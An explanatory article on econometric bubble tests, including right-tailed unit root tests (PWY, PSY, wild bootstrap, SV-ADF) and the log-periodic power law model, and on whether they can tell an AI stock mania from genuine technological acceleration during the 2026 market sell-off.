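# Can bubble-detection econometrics separate AI investment mania from genuine acceleration?

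## What would have to be told apart?

In a speculative bubble, an asset's price rises because buyers hope to resell it for more, not because of the income it will yield. Since the 1980s, econometricians have looked for bubbles by running statistical tests on past prices. Central banks around the world now use one family of these tests to monitor markets, according to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The boom in artificial intelligence (AI) shares, which began in late 2022, is a hard case for these tests. It resembles the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when internet shares soared before crashing. But AI is also a real technology, and a large and lasting rise in profits would justify much higher share prices without a bubble.

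On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). On 4 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had begun trading on 19 November, after a share sale that valued it at $1.41 trillion. Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was still at a record in the third quarter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in those three months, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole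 of 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024.

### Price, cash flows and the bubble component

The owner of a share receives dividends and, on selling, the market price. If investors require a return of R a year, today's price must equal the price and dividend they expect next year, divided by 1 + R. Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after, and so on, so today's price can be split into two parts. The fundamental value is the discounted value of all the cash that investors expect the share to pay. The bubble component is the rest, which rests on expected resale at a higher price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a verbal definition of this idea from the economist Joseph Stiglitz in 1990, under which a price contains a bubble if it is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and not because of fundamentals.

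Most of the tests work with logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. John Campbell and Robert Shiller derived the logarithmic version of the present-value model in 1988:

pₜ = k + dₜ + Σⱼ ρʲ Eₜ[Δdₜ₊₁₊ⱼ − rₜ₊₁₊ⱼ] + bₜ

In this formula, pₜ is the logarithm of the price in year t, dₜ is the logarithm of the dividend, and Eₜ is what investors expect as of year t. Δd is dividend growth in a later year, r is the return on the share in that year, and the sum Σ runs over all future years (j = 0, 1, 2, ...). The constant k doesn't affect the argument. The discount factor ρ is slightly below one and depends on the average ratio of dividends to prices; Chen and colleagues put it at about 0.97 a year for the postwar US market. Everything before the last term is the logarithm of fundamental value. The last term, bₜ, is the bubble component, formally the discounted value of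 the price in the infinitely distant future. The formula is an approximation that works best when dividend yields stay near their average, and it suits a broad index better than a young company that pays no dividend.

A rational investor who buys into a bubble of this kind must expect the bubble to grow at the discount rate, according to Taylor's (2025) lecture notes, *Detecting Financial Bubbles*. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and will pay a dividend of $3.30 over the year, and investors require a return of 7%. A buyer who pays $100 needs $107 back, so the fundamental value must reach $103.70 by the end of the year. If the share costs $110 instead, the buyer needs $117.70 and receives the same dividend, so the price must reach $114.40. The overpayment then grows from $10 to $10.70, or by 7%.

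The logarithmic formula measures the proportional gap between price and fundamental value. In the example, that gap grows by about 3%, from 10% to 10.3%. It grows because a buyer who overpays earns a lower dividend yield and needs the price to rise faster to make up the shortfall. In symbols, Eₜ[bₜ₊₁] = bₜ/ρ. With ρ = 0.97, the factor 1/ρ is 1.031, so the gap is expected to grow by about 3% a year.

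That 3% is an average over all possible outcomes, including crashes. If the bubble has a one-in-ten chance of vanishing in any given year, the gap has to widen by about 15% in each year it survives to compensate buyers for the risk. Real bubbles, if they are of this type, should therefore grow much faster than 3% a year until they burst.

Fundamental value does not have to compound this way. If dividends grow at a steady average rate with random ups and downs, and the required return is constant, then the logarithm of fundamental value drifts upwards and wanders but does not accelerate. Economists therefore looked for prices that compound this way while dividends do not.

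### Random walks, explosive series and false alarms

*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007) is the working-paper version of a study that founded the modern tests. It plots three series in which each month's value equals the previous month's value multiplied by a coefficient φ, plus a random step. The coefficient is 0.9 in the first series, 1.0 in the second and 1.02 in the third. It determines what happens to a shock over time, which the table shows for a single jump of 10 points.

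| Coefficient φ | Left after 10 months | After 50 months | After 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (stationary) | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 (random walk) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.02 (explosive) | 12.2 | 26.9 | 72.4 |

If φ is 0.9, the shock fades, and statisticians call the series stationary. If φ is exactly one, the series is a random walk, the simplest series with a unit root. Each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, and shocks neither fade nor grow. If φ is above one, the series is explosive and deviations compound.

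The last two are easy to confuse by eye, because a random walk can climb a long way by luck. A test needs a rule for deciding when luck is no longer a good enough explanation. A crude rule could look only at where the series stands after 100 months. If the series starts at zero and its random steps have a standard deviation of one point, a random walk ends more than 16.4 points up in 5% of cases. An analyst who raises the alarm above 16.4 is using that number as the critical value. The test then has a size of 5%, meaning that it gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no bubble. If φ is really 1.02, the series ends above 16.4 in about 32% of cases. That is the test's power, the share of real episodes that it detects. (Half of the explosive paths head downwards, which is one reason the figure is so low.) A stricter critical value of 23.3 would cut false alarms to 1% and power to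 26%.

The size is only as reliable as the model of a bubble-free world used to calculate it. If the random walk also grows by a tenth of a point a month, it passes 16.4 in 26% of cases, even with no bubble. The tests in actual use are more sophisticated and make some allowance for steady growth. It is harder to allow for growth that itself speeds up for a time, which a technological revolution could produce.

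The field's first problem was that its tests had low power, meaning they often missed bubbles. In 1988 Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman tested US share prices from 1871 to 1986. The monthly or yearly changes in an explosive series are also explosive, but the changes in share prices looked stationary. Prices and dividends also seemed to move together over the long run. Diba and Grossman concluded that the market had contained no bubble. Three years later George Evans simulated bubbles that swell, collapse and start again. The standard tests mostly missed them, because the collapses made the whole series look like a random walk or even a stationary series. This greatly weakened the earlier finding, since a test that rarely detects bubbles provides little evidence that a market has none. Phillips and colleagues responded by testing stretches of the record separately, so that a collapse in one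 period could not hide an explosion in another.

### Mania, genuine acceleration, or both

Two hypotheses could explain the AI boom. Under mania, a large bubble component, bₜ, sustains AI prices and investment, and buyers are counting on selling to other buyers. Under genuine acceleration, real gains in what AI systems can do make cash flows grow faster, and prices and investment reflect that growth. Expected dividend growth in the formula is then high and bₜ is close to zero. Chen and colleagues describe the alternatives as "a speculative bubble, or a rational repricing of the economy's productive capacity".

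Both hypotheses predict a steep rise in prices, so the rise cannot distinguish between them. A finding that prices were explosive cannot do so either without further assumptions. Phillips and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, calling their approach "compatible with several different explanations", among them herd behaviour and rational responses to economic fundamentals. Explosive prices imply a bubble if dividends are not explosive and the discount rate is constant. Their paper also shows that a changing discount rate can produce explosive prices without a bubble.

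A fall in prices is hardly more conclusive, since prices can fall because a bubble is deflating or because fundamental value has dropped. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008, and attributed the losses to fears of tougher AI regulation and the prospect of continued high interest rates. Tougher regulation would lower fundamental value by reducing expected cash flows, and higher interest rates would lower it by raising the return that investors require. But a strategist at the bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling" in the same month, which sounds more like a bubble deflating.

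Prices can also be badly wrong without a bubble component. Investors may sincerely expect profits that never arrive, and be willing to hold the shares for those profits alone. Fundamental value depends on the cash flows investors expect, so it is high in this case, and the later crash corrects a mistaken forecast. This is neither mania nor genuine acceleration, but it could look like either on a chart.

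Finally, the two hypotheses can both be true. AI may have made a share worth far more than it was three years ago, and the share may still sell for more than it is worth. The hypotheses can also hold for different companies. Wang and Chen, reviewing the evidence in May 2026, judged AI to be a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw bubble-like pricing mainly in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, while the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure had substantial revenue and high margins to support their prices. They based this judgement on many kinds of evidence rather than one decisive test, but it shows why a single yes or no for "AI stocks" may be the wrong goal. A test on a broad index combines the listed companies and leaves out the private ones.

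### Prices, investment and technology

Arguments about an AI bubble often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether shares are overpriced, whether companies are investing too much, and whether the technology is advancing.

A share is overpriced when its price exceeds the discounted value of the cash flows behind it. The ratio of price to earnings is a rough guide. In March 2026 the ratio for the broad US market was approaching dot-com levels, though the ratios of the big technology companies were comparatively lower, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), a review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Bubble tests bear directly on overpricing because they use price data.

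Overinvestment depends on whether data centres and chips will earn back what they cost. According to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), the December sell-off centred on doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending. The early figures are hard to interpret. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). But any large building programme costs money before it earns any, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Wasteful investment also doesn't imply overpriced shares, because shareholders may have marked a company down already and some of the losses may fall on lenders. BIS economists found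 that the largest AI spenders issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

Technical progress is also a separate matter. The internet became central to the economy, but Wang and Chen point out that many internet companies of the late 1990s were dramatically overvalued. Progress can also push share prices down. Software companies lost almost 30% of their market value between October 2025 and February 2026, as investors feared AI would disrupt their business. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its shares fell by almost 13% the next day, after total revenue and earnings missed forecasts and investors worried that AI was hurting Google's search business.

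## How does a right-tailed unit root test detect a bubble?

A right-tailed unit root test estimates the coefficient φ from past prices and signals a bubble when the estimate is further above one than chance would readily explain. Early tests such as Diba and Grossman's analyzed a long record all at once, which is why the standard tests missed most of Evans's simulated bubbles.

### How a crash hides a bubble

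Suppose a bubble component starts at 10 points and grows by 15% a year. After nine years it has reached 35.2 points, and in the tenth year it falls back to 10. Then the cycle starts again. (It falls to 10 and not to zero because investors expect a rational bubble to grow in proportion to its size, so a bubble of zero would stay at zero. Evans's simulated bubbles left a small remnant for the same reason.)

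To estimate φ, an analyst can plot each year's change against the level at the start of that year and fit a straight line. The slope estimates φ − 1. It is positive if the series grows by larger amounts when it is high.

| Years in the sample | Slope | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9, before the crash | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 to 10, including the crash | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 19, up to the second peak | −0.30 | 0.70 |
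| 10 to 19, the second rise alone | 0.15 | 1.15 |

In the rising years every change is 15% of the level, so the slope is 0.15. In the crash, the highest level is followed by a fall of 25.2 points, and that one observation turns the slope sharply negative. An estimate of 0.44 would mean that shocks lose more than half their size each year, which is the opposite of a bubble. Leaving the crash out of the sample helps, but using a longer record doesn't, since a hundred complete cycles would give the same estimate as one.

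### The regression and its t-statistic

The modern tests fit the same kind of line to real prices, with some extra terms:

Δyₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + ψ₁ Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖ Δyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the price in month t, usually in logarithms, and Δyₜ is its change since the month before. The slope β equals φ − 1, so it is zero for a random walk and positive for an explosive series. The constant α allows for steady growth. The k lagged changes absorb short-run momentum, which could otherwise be mistaken for explosive growth. The last term, εₜ, is the month's random shock. Statisticians call this the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) regression.

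The ADF test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If the estimate is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.008, the statistic is 2.5. Economists more often use this regression to check whether a series is stationary, by looking for large negative values. To test for a bubble, they look for large positive values, in the right tail of the distribution.

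Even a β of 0.02 matters, because the deviation compounds. With φ = 1.02 in monthly data, it doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.02 = 35 months. If a share starts about 10% too expensive, so that its log price is 0.1 too high, the gap reaches 0.2 after 35 months, 0.4 after 70 and 0.8 after 105, when the price is more than twice the fundamental value. A bubble that grows by 15% a year has a monthly φ of about 1.012 and doubles in five years. A bubble that grows at the theoretical average of 3% a year has a φ of about 1.0025 and takes about 23 years to double, which makes it very hard to tell from a random walk.

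The usual tables for t-statistics don't apply because the estimate of φ tends to come out below one even when φ is exactly one, which pushes the ADF statistic down. In a large sample, only about 5% of random walks produce a statistic above −0.1, so −0.1 would be the 5% critical value for a single test on the full sample. The modern tests use many samples and need higher critical values.

### Moving the window

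The PWY method, published in 2011 by Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu, repeats the regression on a sample that starts in the first month and grows by one month at a time. Some of these samples end before the first crash. The test statistic, called SADF for "sup ADF", is the largest ADF value from these regressions.

A second bubble is harder for PWY to find. Every sample that reaches it also contains the first crash, as in the third row of the table above, where the estimate is 0.70 even at the second peak. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, solved this by letting the start of the sample move as well. Their method is known as PSY. If ADF(s, e) is the statistic from a regression on months s to e, the three statistics are:

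SADF = the largest ADF(1, e) over all end months e

BSADF(e) = the largest ADF(s, e) over all start months s

GSADF = the largest BSADF(e) over all end months e

The "B" stands for backward, because the analyst fixes the last month and extends the sample back in time. The "G" stands for generalised.

Each sample must be long enough for a meaningful regression. The usual rule sets the minimum window at a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the record, where T is the number of observations. For 611 months, or about 51 years, the fraction is 0.083 and the minimum window is about 50 months. The record length and the minimum window together determine the number of regressions.

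| Statistic | Start of sample | End of sample | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF, full sample | month 1 | month 611 | 1 |
| SADF | month 1 | months 50 to 611 | 562 |
| BSADF for the last month | months 1 to 562 | month 611 | 562 |
| GSADF | any | any, at least 50 months later | 158,203 |

Some of the 158,203 test statistics will be high by chance, so the critical value for the largest has to allow for this. No simple formula gives that value, so econometricians simulate it. They generate perhaps 2,000 random walks of 611 months, run all 158,203 regressions on each, and record each walk's GSADF. The critical value is the level that only 5% of the random walks exceed. For samples of several hundred months, it is a little above 2, compared with about 1.5 for SADF.

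These simulations need a precise model of a market without bubbles. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013), the working-paper version of the PSY article, uses a random walk with a small upward drift of d/T^η per month, where d is a constant and η controls how fast the drift shrinks in longer samples. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of one point, they typically move the series about 25 points (√611) over 611 months. With d = 1, the drift adds one point over that period if η = 1, but about 25 points if η = ½. The critical values therefore depend on a judgement about how much steady growth is normal.

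Moving both ends of the window can greatly improve detection. On S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2010, Phillips and colleagues found only two episodes with the PWY method, including the 1990s boom but not 2007–2008. With PSY, they found the well-known episodes across the whole record.

### Dating an episode

GSADF gives a single result for the whole record, and BSADF dates the episodes. An episode starts in the first month when BSADF rises above that month's critical value and ends in the first later month when it drops below. Each BSADF value uses only data up to its own month, so a central bank can update the calculation as prices arrive. The rule usually requires an episode to last at least log(T) months, which is about six for T = 611, so that brief spikes don't count.

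The estimated start is the month of the alarm, not the first month of the window that triggered it. The alarm tends to come after the true start because every window covers at least 50 months, so a new bubble has to grow for a while before it dominates any of them.

If each month has its own 5% critical value, the test statistic for a market with no bubble will still exceed it in about 5% of months, or 28 of the 562. Those months tend to cluster because neighbouring windows share most of their data, and a cluster looks like a bubble episode. GSADF comes first because it limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole record to 5%. If the GSADF statistic is below its critical value, the dates are much less trustworthy.

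### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the price behaved more explosively over at least one stretch than the simulated random walks usually do. That points to a bubble only if dividends are not explosive and the discount rate is constant. In the working paper, Phillips and colleagues also require that any fundamentals the analyst can't observe be no more explosive than a random walk. The analyst can easily check dividends but not these unobserved fundamentals, which would include any profits that investors foresee but companies have not yet earned. Chen and colleagues show that a wave of technology adoption can make fundamental value explosive even without a bubble.

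The test can flag falling prices as well as rising ones, because a price that falls faster and faster is also explosive. The episodes PSY identified in the S&P 500 include the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974. An analyst has to look at the chart to see which way the price was moving.

The statistic also does not measure how overpriced an asset is or when its price will fall. BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) reported that both the S&P 500 and gold had entered explosive territory, but cautioned that the test "provides no information on when bubbles may burst". The test could flag gold, which pays no income, only because it uses the path of the price and ignores cash flows.

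### Choices that change the answer

Before running the test, the analyst has to choose between dollar prices and their logarithms. A share that rises by a steady 8% a year gains $8 in its first year from $100, and almost $16 in its tenth. Because the gains grow with the price, the dollar series is explosive, with a yearly φ of 1.08, but the logarithm rises in a straight line. A test on dollar prices can therefore flag ordinary compound growth as a bubble, while a test on log prices responds only if percentage growth speeds up.

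The ratio of price to dividends is the other common choice, and Phillips and colleagues used it for the S&P 500. It removes growth that has already shown up in dividends, but not growth that investors expect in the future. It can't be calculated for a company that pays no dividend, and it can also rise because companies buy back shares instead of paying dividends.

Daily data offer more observations than monthly data but not a longer history. A monthly φ of 1.02 becomes a daily φ of about 1.0009, so each day adds very little information about explosiveness. The same 51 years contain roughly 12,800 trading days, for which the window rule sets a minimum window of about 330 days, or 16 months, compared with 50 months for monthly data. The daily test therefore searches for much shorter episodes and needs about 78 million regressions. Daily and monthly tests on the same share can give different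 results simply because they search for bubbles of different lengths.

The start date matters most for PWY, because all its samples begin there and an early crash stays in every later sample. PSY is less sensitive to the start date, but its minimum window still depends on how much history the analyst includes. For the 1,680 months from 1871 to 2010, the rule gives a minimum window of about 90 months. Starting in 1871 rather than a century later therefore raises the minimum from about four years to more than seven, which makes a young bubble at the end of the record harder to detect.

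Finally, the analyst chooses k, the number of lagged changes. Too few lags can let ordinary momentum affect the estimate of β, but too many leave the regression with too little data for the coefficients it must estimate. In a 50-month window, going from one lag to twelve cuts the usable observations from 48 to 37 and raises the number of coefficients from three to fourteen.

### When volatility changes

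The simulated random walks take steps of the same typical size throughout, but real share prices are more volatile in some years than in others. This mismatch can cause false alarms.

If the steps of a random walk triple in size halfway through, the series wanders much further from its old level in the second half. If it happens to wander upwards, large increases appear at high levels and small changes at low levels, which can produce a positive β in the regression. The estimate also looks more precise than it is, because the standard error is calculated as if all observations were equally noisy. The observations far from the old level are the noisiest, and they also have the most influence on the slope.

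Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2016) found in *Tests for explosive financial bubbles in the presence of non-stationary volatility* that permanent shifts of this kind can make PWY raise far too many false alarms. The correct critical value depends on when volatility changed and by how much, so it can't be read from a single table.

Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, which builds a separate set of critical values for each price series. It works as follows:

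1. Take the observed price changes in their original order.
2. Multiply each change by its own random number, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and variance one.
3. Add up the results to form an artificial price series, and compute the test statistic on it.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that 5% of the artificial series exceed as the critical value.

The random numbers scramble the signs, which destroys any sustained run-up, but a turbulent month stays turbulent. The artificial series therefore have no bubble and roughly the same history of volatility as the real one. Harvey and colleagues found that the bootstrap kept false alarms under control without losing power, even though the large price changes in a real bubble might be expected to inflate the critical values and hide the bubble. They compared it with a version of PWY whose critical value was corrected for the true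 volatility, which an analyst could never know in practice. When they applied the bootstrap to commodity prices, the evidence for bubbles became considerably weaker.

Even with a corrected critical value, the regression is inefficient because it gives turbulent months as much weight as calm ones. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2018), in *Testing explosive bubbles with time-varying volatility*, therefore estimate how volatility changed over time and give noisy months less weight, which they found can raise power substantially. Because the gain depends on the shape of the bubble and on when volatility changes, they run both the weighted and unweighted tests and use a joint bootstrap to set the critical values for the pair.

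### A test with separate thresholds for start and collapse

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, take a different approach, designed with AI shares in mind. Their SV-ADF test (SV stands for stochastic volatility, meaning volatility that itself moves at random) uses a growing sample with a fixed start, like PWY. It therefore looks for only one bubble per series. The version they recommend replaces the t-statistic with a simpler number:

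SV-ADF = τ(φ̂ − 1)

Here τ is the number of observations so far and φ̂ is the estimate of φ. After 1,000 trading days, an estimate of 1.001 gives a statistic of 1.0.

Sarkar and Wells's main innovation is in how they date bubbles. PWY uses the same threshold for the start and the end of a bubble. They argue that this is a mistake because the price is a random walk before the bubble starts, but by the end the sample contains a long explosive stretch, which changes the statistic's distribution. They also drop PWY's assumption that a crash returns the price close to its level before the bubble. In their model, the price stops growing explosively but may stay high.

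They set the threshold for the start of a bubble at log(n)/10 and the threshold for its collapse at log(n)/2, where n is the number of observations. For 1,000 days these are 0.69 and 3.45. Because daily data are noisy, they also require the statistic to stay above the start threshold for two months or below the collapse threshold for one month.

The case for two thresholds is reasonable, but these values are poorly justified. The threshold for a collapse is five times as high as the one for a start, so a statistic of 2 meets the conditions for both opening and closing an episode. Alarms normally avoid this conflict by using a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. The procedure makes sense if the statistic must rise above 3.45 before a fall below that level can end an episode, but the formal definition doesn't include that condition.

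Sarkar and Wells obtained the start threshold by simulating random walks with changing volatility and finding the value that 10% of them exceed. This value ranges from 0.56 to 0.84 for samples of 500 to 1,000 days, while log(n)/10 rises only from 0.62 to 0.69. At 1,000 days the simulated value is 0.84, so more than 10% of the random walks would exceed the log(n)/10 threshold of 0.69.

The logarithm also fits poorly with their own theory, in which the statistic's distribution without a bubble converges to one that doesn't depend on n. The value that 10% of random walks exceed should then approach a limit, which standard Dickey–Fuller tables put at about −0.85 if the regression includes an intercept, as the published formula does, and 0.93 if it doesn't. The simulated values match neither. A threshold that keeps rising with n does make false alarms vanish in very large samples, but log(n) or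 log(n)/100 would do the same, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The collapse threshold is even less reliable because it comes from simulated bubbles, and the result depends on how strong the bubble is, how long it lasts and how volatility behaves. Sarkar and Wells drew these features at random and averaged the results, so a different mix of bubbles would give a different threshold. Their simulated values jump between −1.0 and 4.6, while the threshold, log(n)/2, rises smoothly from 3.1 to 3.5. At 500 days, the simulated value is −0.26 and the threshold is 3.11.

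The theory also covers a narrower range of volatility than the name suggests. After an early stretch of the sample, the average variance up to any date must be almost the same as the average over the whole sample. The gap must shrink faster than 1/√n, which is about 3% for 1,000 observations. If the variance quadruples halfway through, the average at the midpoint is 60% below the full-sample average, so the theory excludes permanent shifts like those Harvey and colleagues studied. It does allow volatility that rises and falls but averages out, and the large-sample distribution is then the same as with constant volatility.

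In simulations, SV-ADF identified the start of a bubble more often than PWY did in every case that Sarkar and Wells tried. The table shows some of these cases.

| Simulated case | SV-ADF | PWY |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble from 20% to 50% of the sample | 0.976 | 0.949 |
| Bubble from 50% to 65% of the sample | 0.636 | 0.532 |
| Constant volatility | 0.825 | 0.762 |
| Strongly varying volatility | 0.659 | 0.624 |

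Better handling of volatility can't explain most of this advantage, because the advantage is 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points even when volatility is constant and there is nothing to correct. It is only 3.5 to 5.7 points when volatility swings randomly and 4.0 to 6.7 points under GARCH, a standard model in which large shocks make further large shocks likely.

The different thresholds are a more likely explanation. The PWY rule in the comparison uses a threshold of log(log(n))/100, about 0.02 for 1,000 observations, so it can easily signal a bubble before one has begun. SV-ADF has the same problem to a lesser degree. For one weak bubble that ran from 50% to 65% of the way through the sample, its estimates averaged 40% for the start and 44% for the end, both before the bubble began. PWY's averages were 36% and 41%.

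Sarkar and Wells don't report how often either test falsely detects a bubble in finite samples. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of the extra power is a real improvement and how much comes from a difference in false alarm rates. The wild bootstrap is better supported for now because its designers checked both false alarms and power.

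## How does a log-periodic model detect a bubble?

A right-tailed test flags any stretch of prices that looks more explosive than a random walk. The log-periodic power law singularity model (LPPLS, or LPPL in many papers) instead describes one specific path, in which the price grows faster and faster, with ever shorter oscillations, until a critical time. An analyst fits this curve to past prices and diagnoses a bubble if the fit is good and the parameters fall within certain ranges. The fitted critical time is a forecast of when the bubble will end, which right-tailed tests can't provide.

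The idea came from physics. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, trace it to 1991, when the physicist Didier Sornette was studying how pressure tanks for the Ariane rockets fail. He concluded that the tanks' materials give detectable warning signs before they rupture. In 1996 James Feigenbaum and Peter Freund, and independently Sornette, Anders Johansen and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, proposed that markets also give such signs before a crash.

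### From imitation to a formula

Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette published the standard derivation in 2000, and Brée and Joseph (2013) examine it critically in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*. The derivation starts with traders imitating one another. Each trader is either optimistic (+1) or pessimistic (−1). At every step, a trader adds up the positions of the traders they listen to, multiplies the sum by a coupling strength K, and adds a random opinion of their own. The trader becomes an optimist if the total is positive and a pessimist otherwise. When K is small, private opinions dominate and the market is a disordered mixture. As K approaches a critical value, larger and larger groups move together, and a small disturbance can swing much of the market.

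The next step turns imitation into a crash hazard, h(t), which is the probability of a crash in the next day if none has happened yet. The model assumes that K rises smoothly and reaches its critical value at the critical time t_c, and that the hazard rises with the market's sensitivity to small disturbances. Close to t_c, the hazard then follows a power law:

h(t) = H(t_c − t)^(m−1)

H is a positive constant and m lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent is negative and the hazard grows without limit as time approaches t_c. Brée and Joseph point out that the original derivation does not justify the smooth rise in K or the link between imitation and the hazard.

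Investors will hold the asset only if its growth compensates them for this risk. Suppose a crash would take 25% off the price and has a 0.8% chance of happening tomorrow. The expected loss is 0.2%, so the price must rise by about 0.2% on a day without a crash. If κ is the share of the price that a crash would destroy, the growth rate must equal κh(t). Adding up this growth over time gives

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m

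where B = −κH/m. This is the same reasoning that makes a rational bubble grow faster when it is more likely to burst. Sornette and Johansen show that risk-averse investors would demand extra growth on top, which adds noise to the pattern without removing it.

The oscillations need a further assumption about who listens to whom. In the original version, the network starts with two linked traders. A diamond of four links and two new traders then replaces each link, and the process repeats, so the network looks similar at several distinct scales. The hazard in such a network rises in waves, and the price formula becomes

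ln p(t) = A + (t_c − t)^m × [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + θ)]

| Parameter | Role |
|---|---|
| t_c | Critical time, when the growth rate would become infinite |
| A | Logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| B | Size of the run-up (negative in a bubble) |
| m | How strongly growth is concentrated near the end |
| C | Size of the oscillations |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations shorten |
| θ | Where in its cycle the oscillation starts |

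Stock markets have no obvious structure of nested diamonds. Sornette and Johansen reply that many other mechanisms can produce the same oscillations. This makes the formula less dependent on the diamond structure, but it also means that finding the oscillations in prices is weak evidence for any particular cause.

### A worked example

With m = 0.5, B = −0.04, no oscillation and time in days, the growth rate is 0.02/√(t_c − t) per day. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that a crash would cut the price by 25%.

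| Days before t_c | Price as share of final price | Growth per day | Crash hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 82% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 92% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The growth rate doubles between 100 and 25 days before the critical time, t_c, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left, which falls by a factor of four. Steady compound growth would keep the third column constant. The "singularity" in the model's name refers to the growth rate becoming infinite at t_c, though the price stays finite.

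A crash can come before the critical time, t_c, or not at all. In this example, a bubble that has not crashed by 100 days before t_c has about a 20% chance of reaching it without a crash. *Financial bubbles* (2014) therefore describes t_c as the most probable time for a change of regime. This makes the model hard to refute with a single failed forecast, so a fair test needs many.

The oscillations depend on the logarithm of the time left until t_c. A full cycle ends when the time left has shrunk by a factor of e^(2π/ω), which is about 2.7 for ω = 6.28. If one cycle starts 100 days before t_c, the next ones start 37, 14 and 5 days before it, so the cycles last 63, 23 and 9 days.

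These waves have to be small. A hazard is a probability and can't be negative, so the fitted price can never fall before the crash. Brée and Joseph show that C therefore can't exceed a fraction m/√(m² + ω²) of B. In the example that fraction is 8%, which allows waves of about 3% of the price 100 days before the critical time. If a share typically moves by 1% a day, its random movements add up to about 10% over 100 days, so an analyst has to find a regular wave in much larger noise.

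### Fitting the curve

Fitting the model usually means finding the seven parameters that minimise the squared distance between the curve and the observed prices. This is difficult because the error has many local minima, so a search can stop at one and miss a better fit. Early studies searched over four parameters (t_c, m, ω and θ) and calculated the other three from them.

Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette made the search easier in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011), which appeared in a journal in 2013. An appendix to *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) gives the steps. The method replaces the single shifted cosine with an ordinary cosine and sine:

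C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + θ) = C₁ cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + C₂ sin(ω ln(t_c − t))

The phase θ disappears, and C₁ and C₂ enter the formula linearly, as A and B do. For any trial values of t_c, m and ω, ordinary least squares gives the best A, B, C₁ and C₂ directly, so the computer has to search over only three parameters. With 20 trial values for each, it checks 8,000 combinations instead of 160,000.

A better search can't help when very different curves fit almost equally well. Brée and Joseph found this in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, which peaked at 1,655 points in November 1980. Their best fit had a typical error of 35.0 points and put the crash 52 days ahead. A second, with an error of 35.6 points, put it 26 days ahead, and a third, with an error of 37.0, put it three days ahead. The forecasts spanned seven weeks, although the errors differed by only two points, about 0.1% of the index.

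Analysts therefore discard fits whose parameters look wrong for a bubble. For their Hang Seng forecasts, Sornette and Johansen required B to be negative, m to lie between 0.1 and 0.8, and ω between 6 and 9. They also required the result to hold when the start and end dates changed slightly. The ranges differ between studies. An earlier test, which used an extended version of the formula, accepted m from 0.45 to 0.85 and ω from 4 to 14. Brée and Joseph used 0.15 to 0.51 for m and 4.8 to 7.9 for ω, taking both ranges from a 2003 paper by Johansen. These filters serve the same purpose as critical values in a right-tailed test, but their false-alarm rate isn't known.

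Fitting the model to many windows makes the result less dependent on a single start date. For a forecast on Brazilian shares in 2009, Sornette's group fitted 212 windows of different lengths, and 69 of them met its criteria. The share of qualifying windows, here 33%, can serve as a confidence indicator, but it isn't the probability of a bubble. The windows share most of their data, so the 69 qualifying fits are far from independent evidence.

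### The Financial Bubble Experiment

A method with this many choices is easy to adjust after the fact. Sornette's group at ETH Zurich recognised this problem and began a series of sealed forecasts in November 2009. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. The group wrote each forecast in a document and at first published only the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. It promised to reveal every forecast, successful or not, and released the documents six months later.

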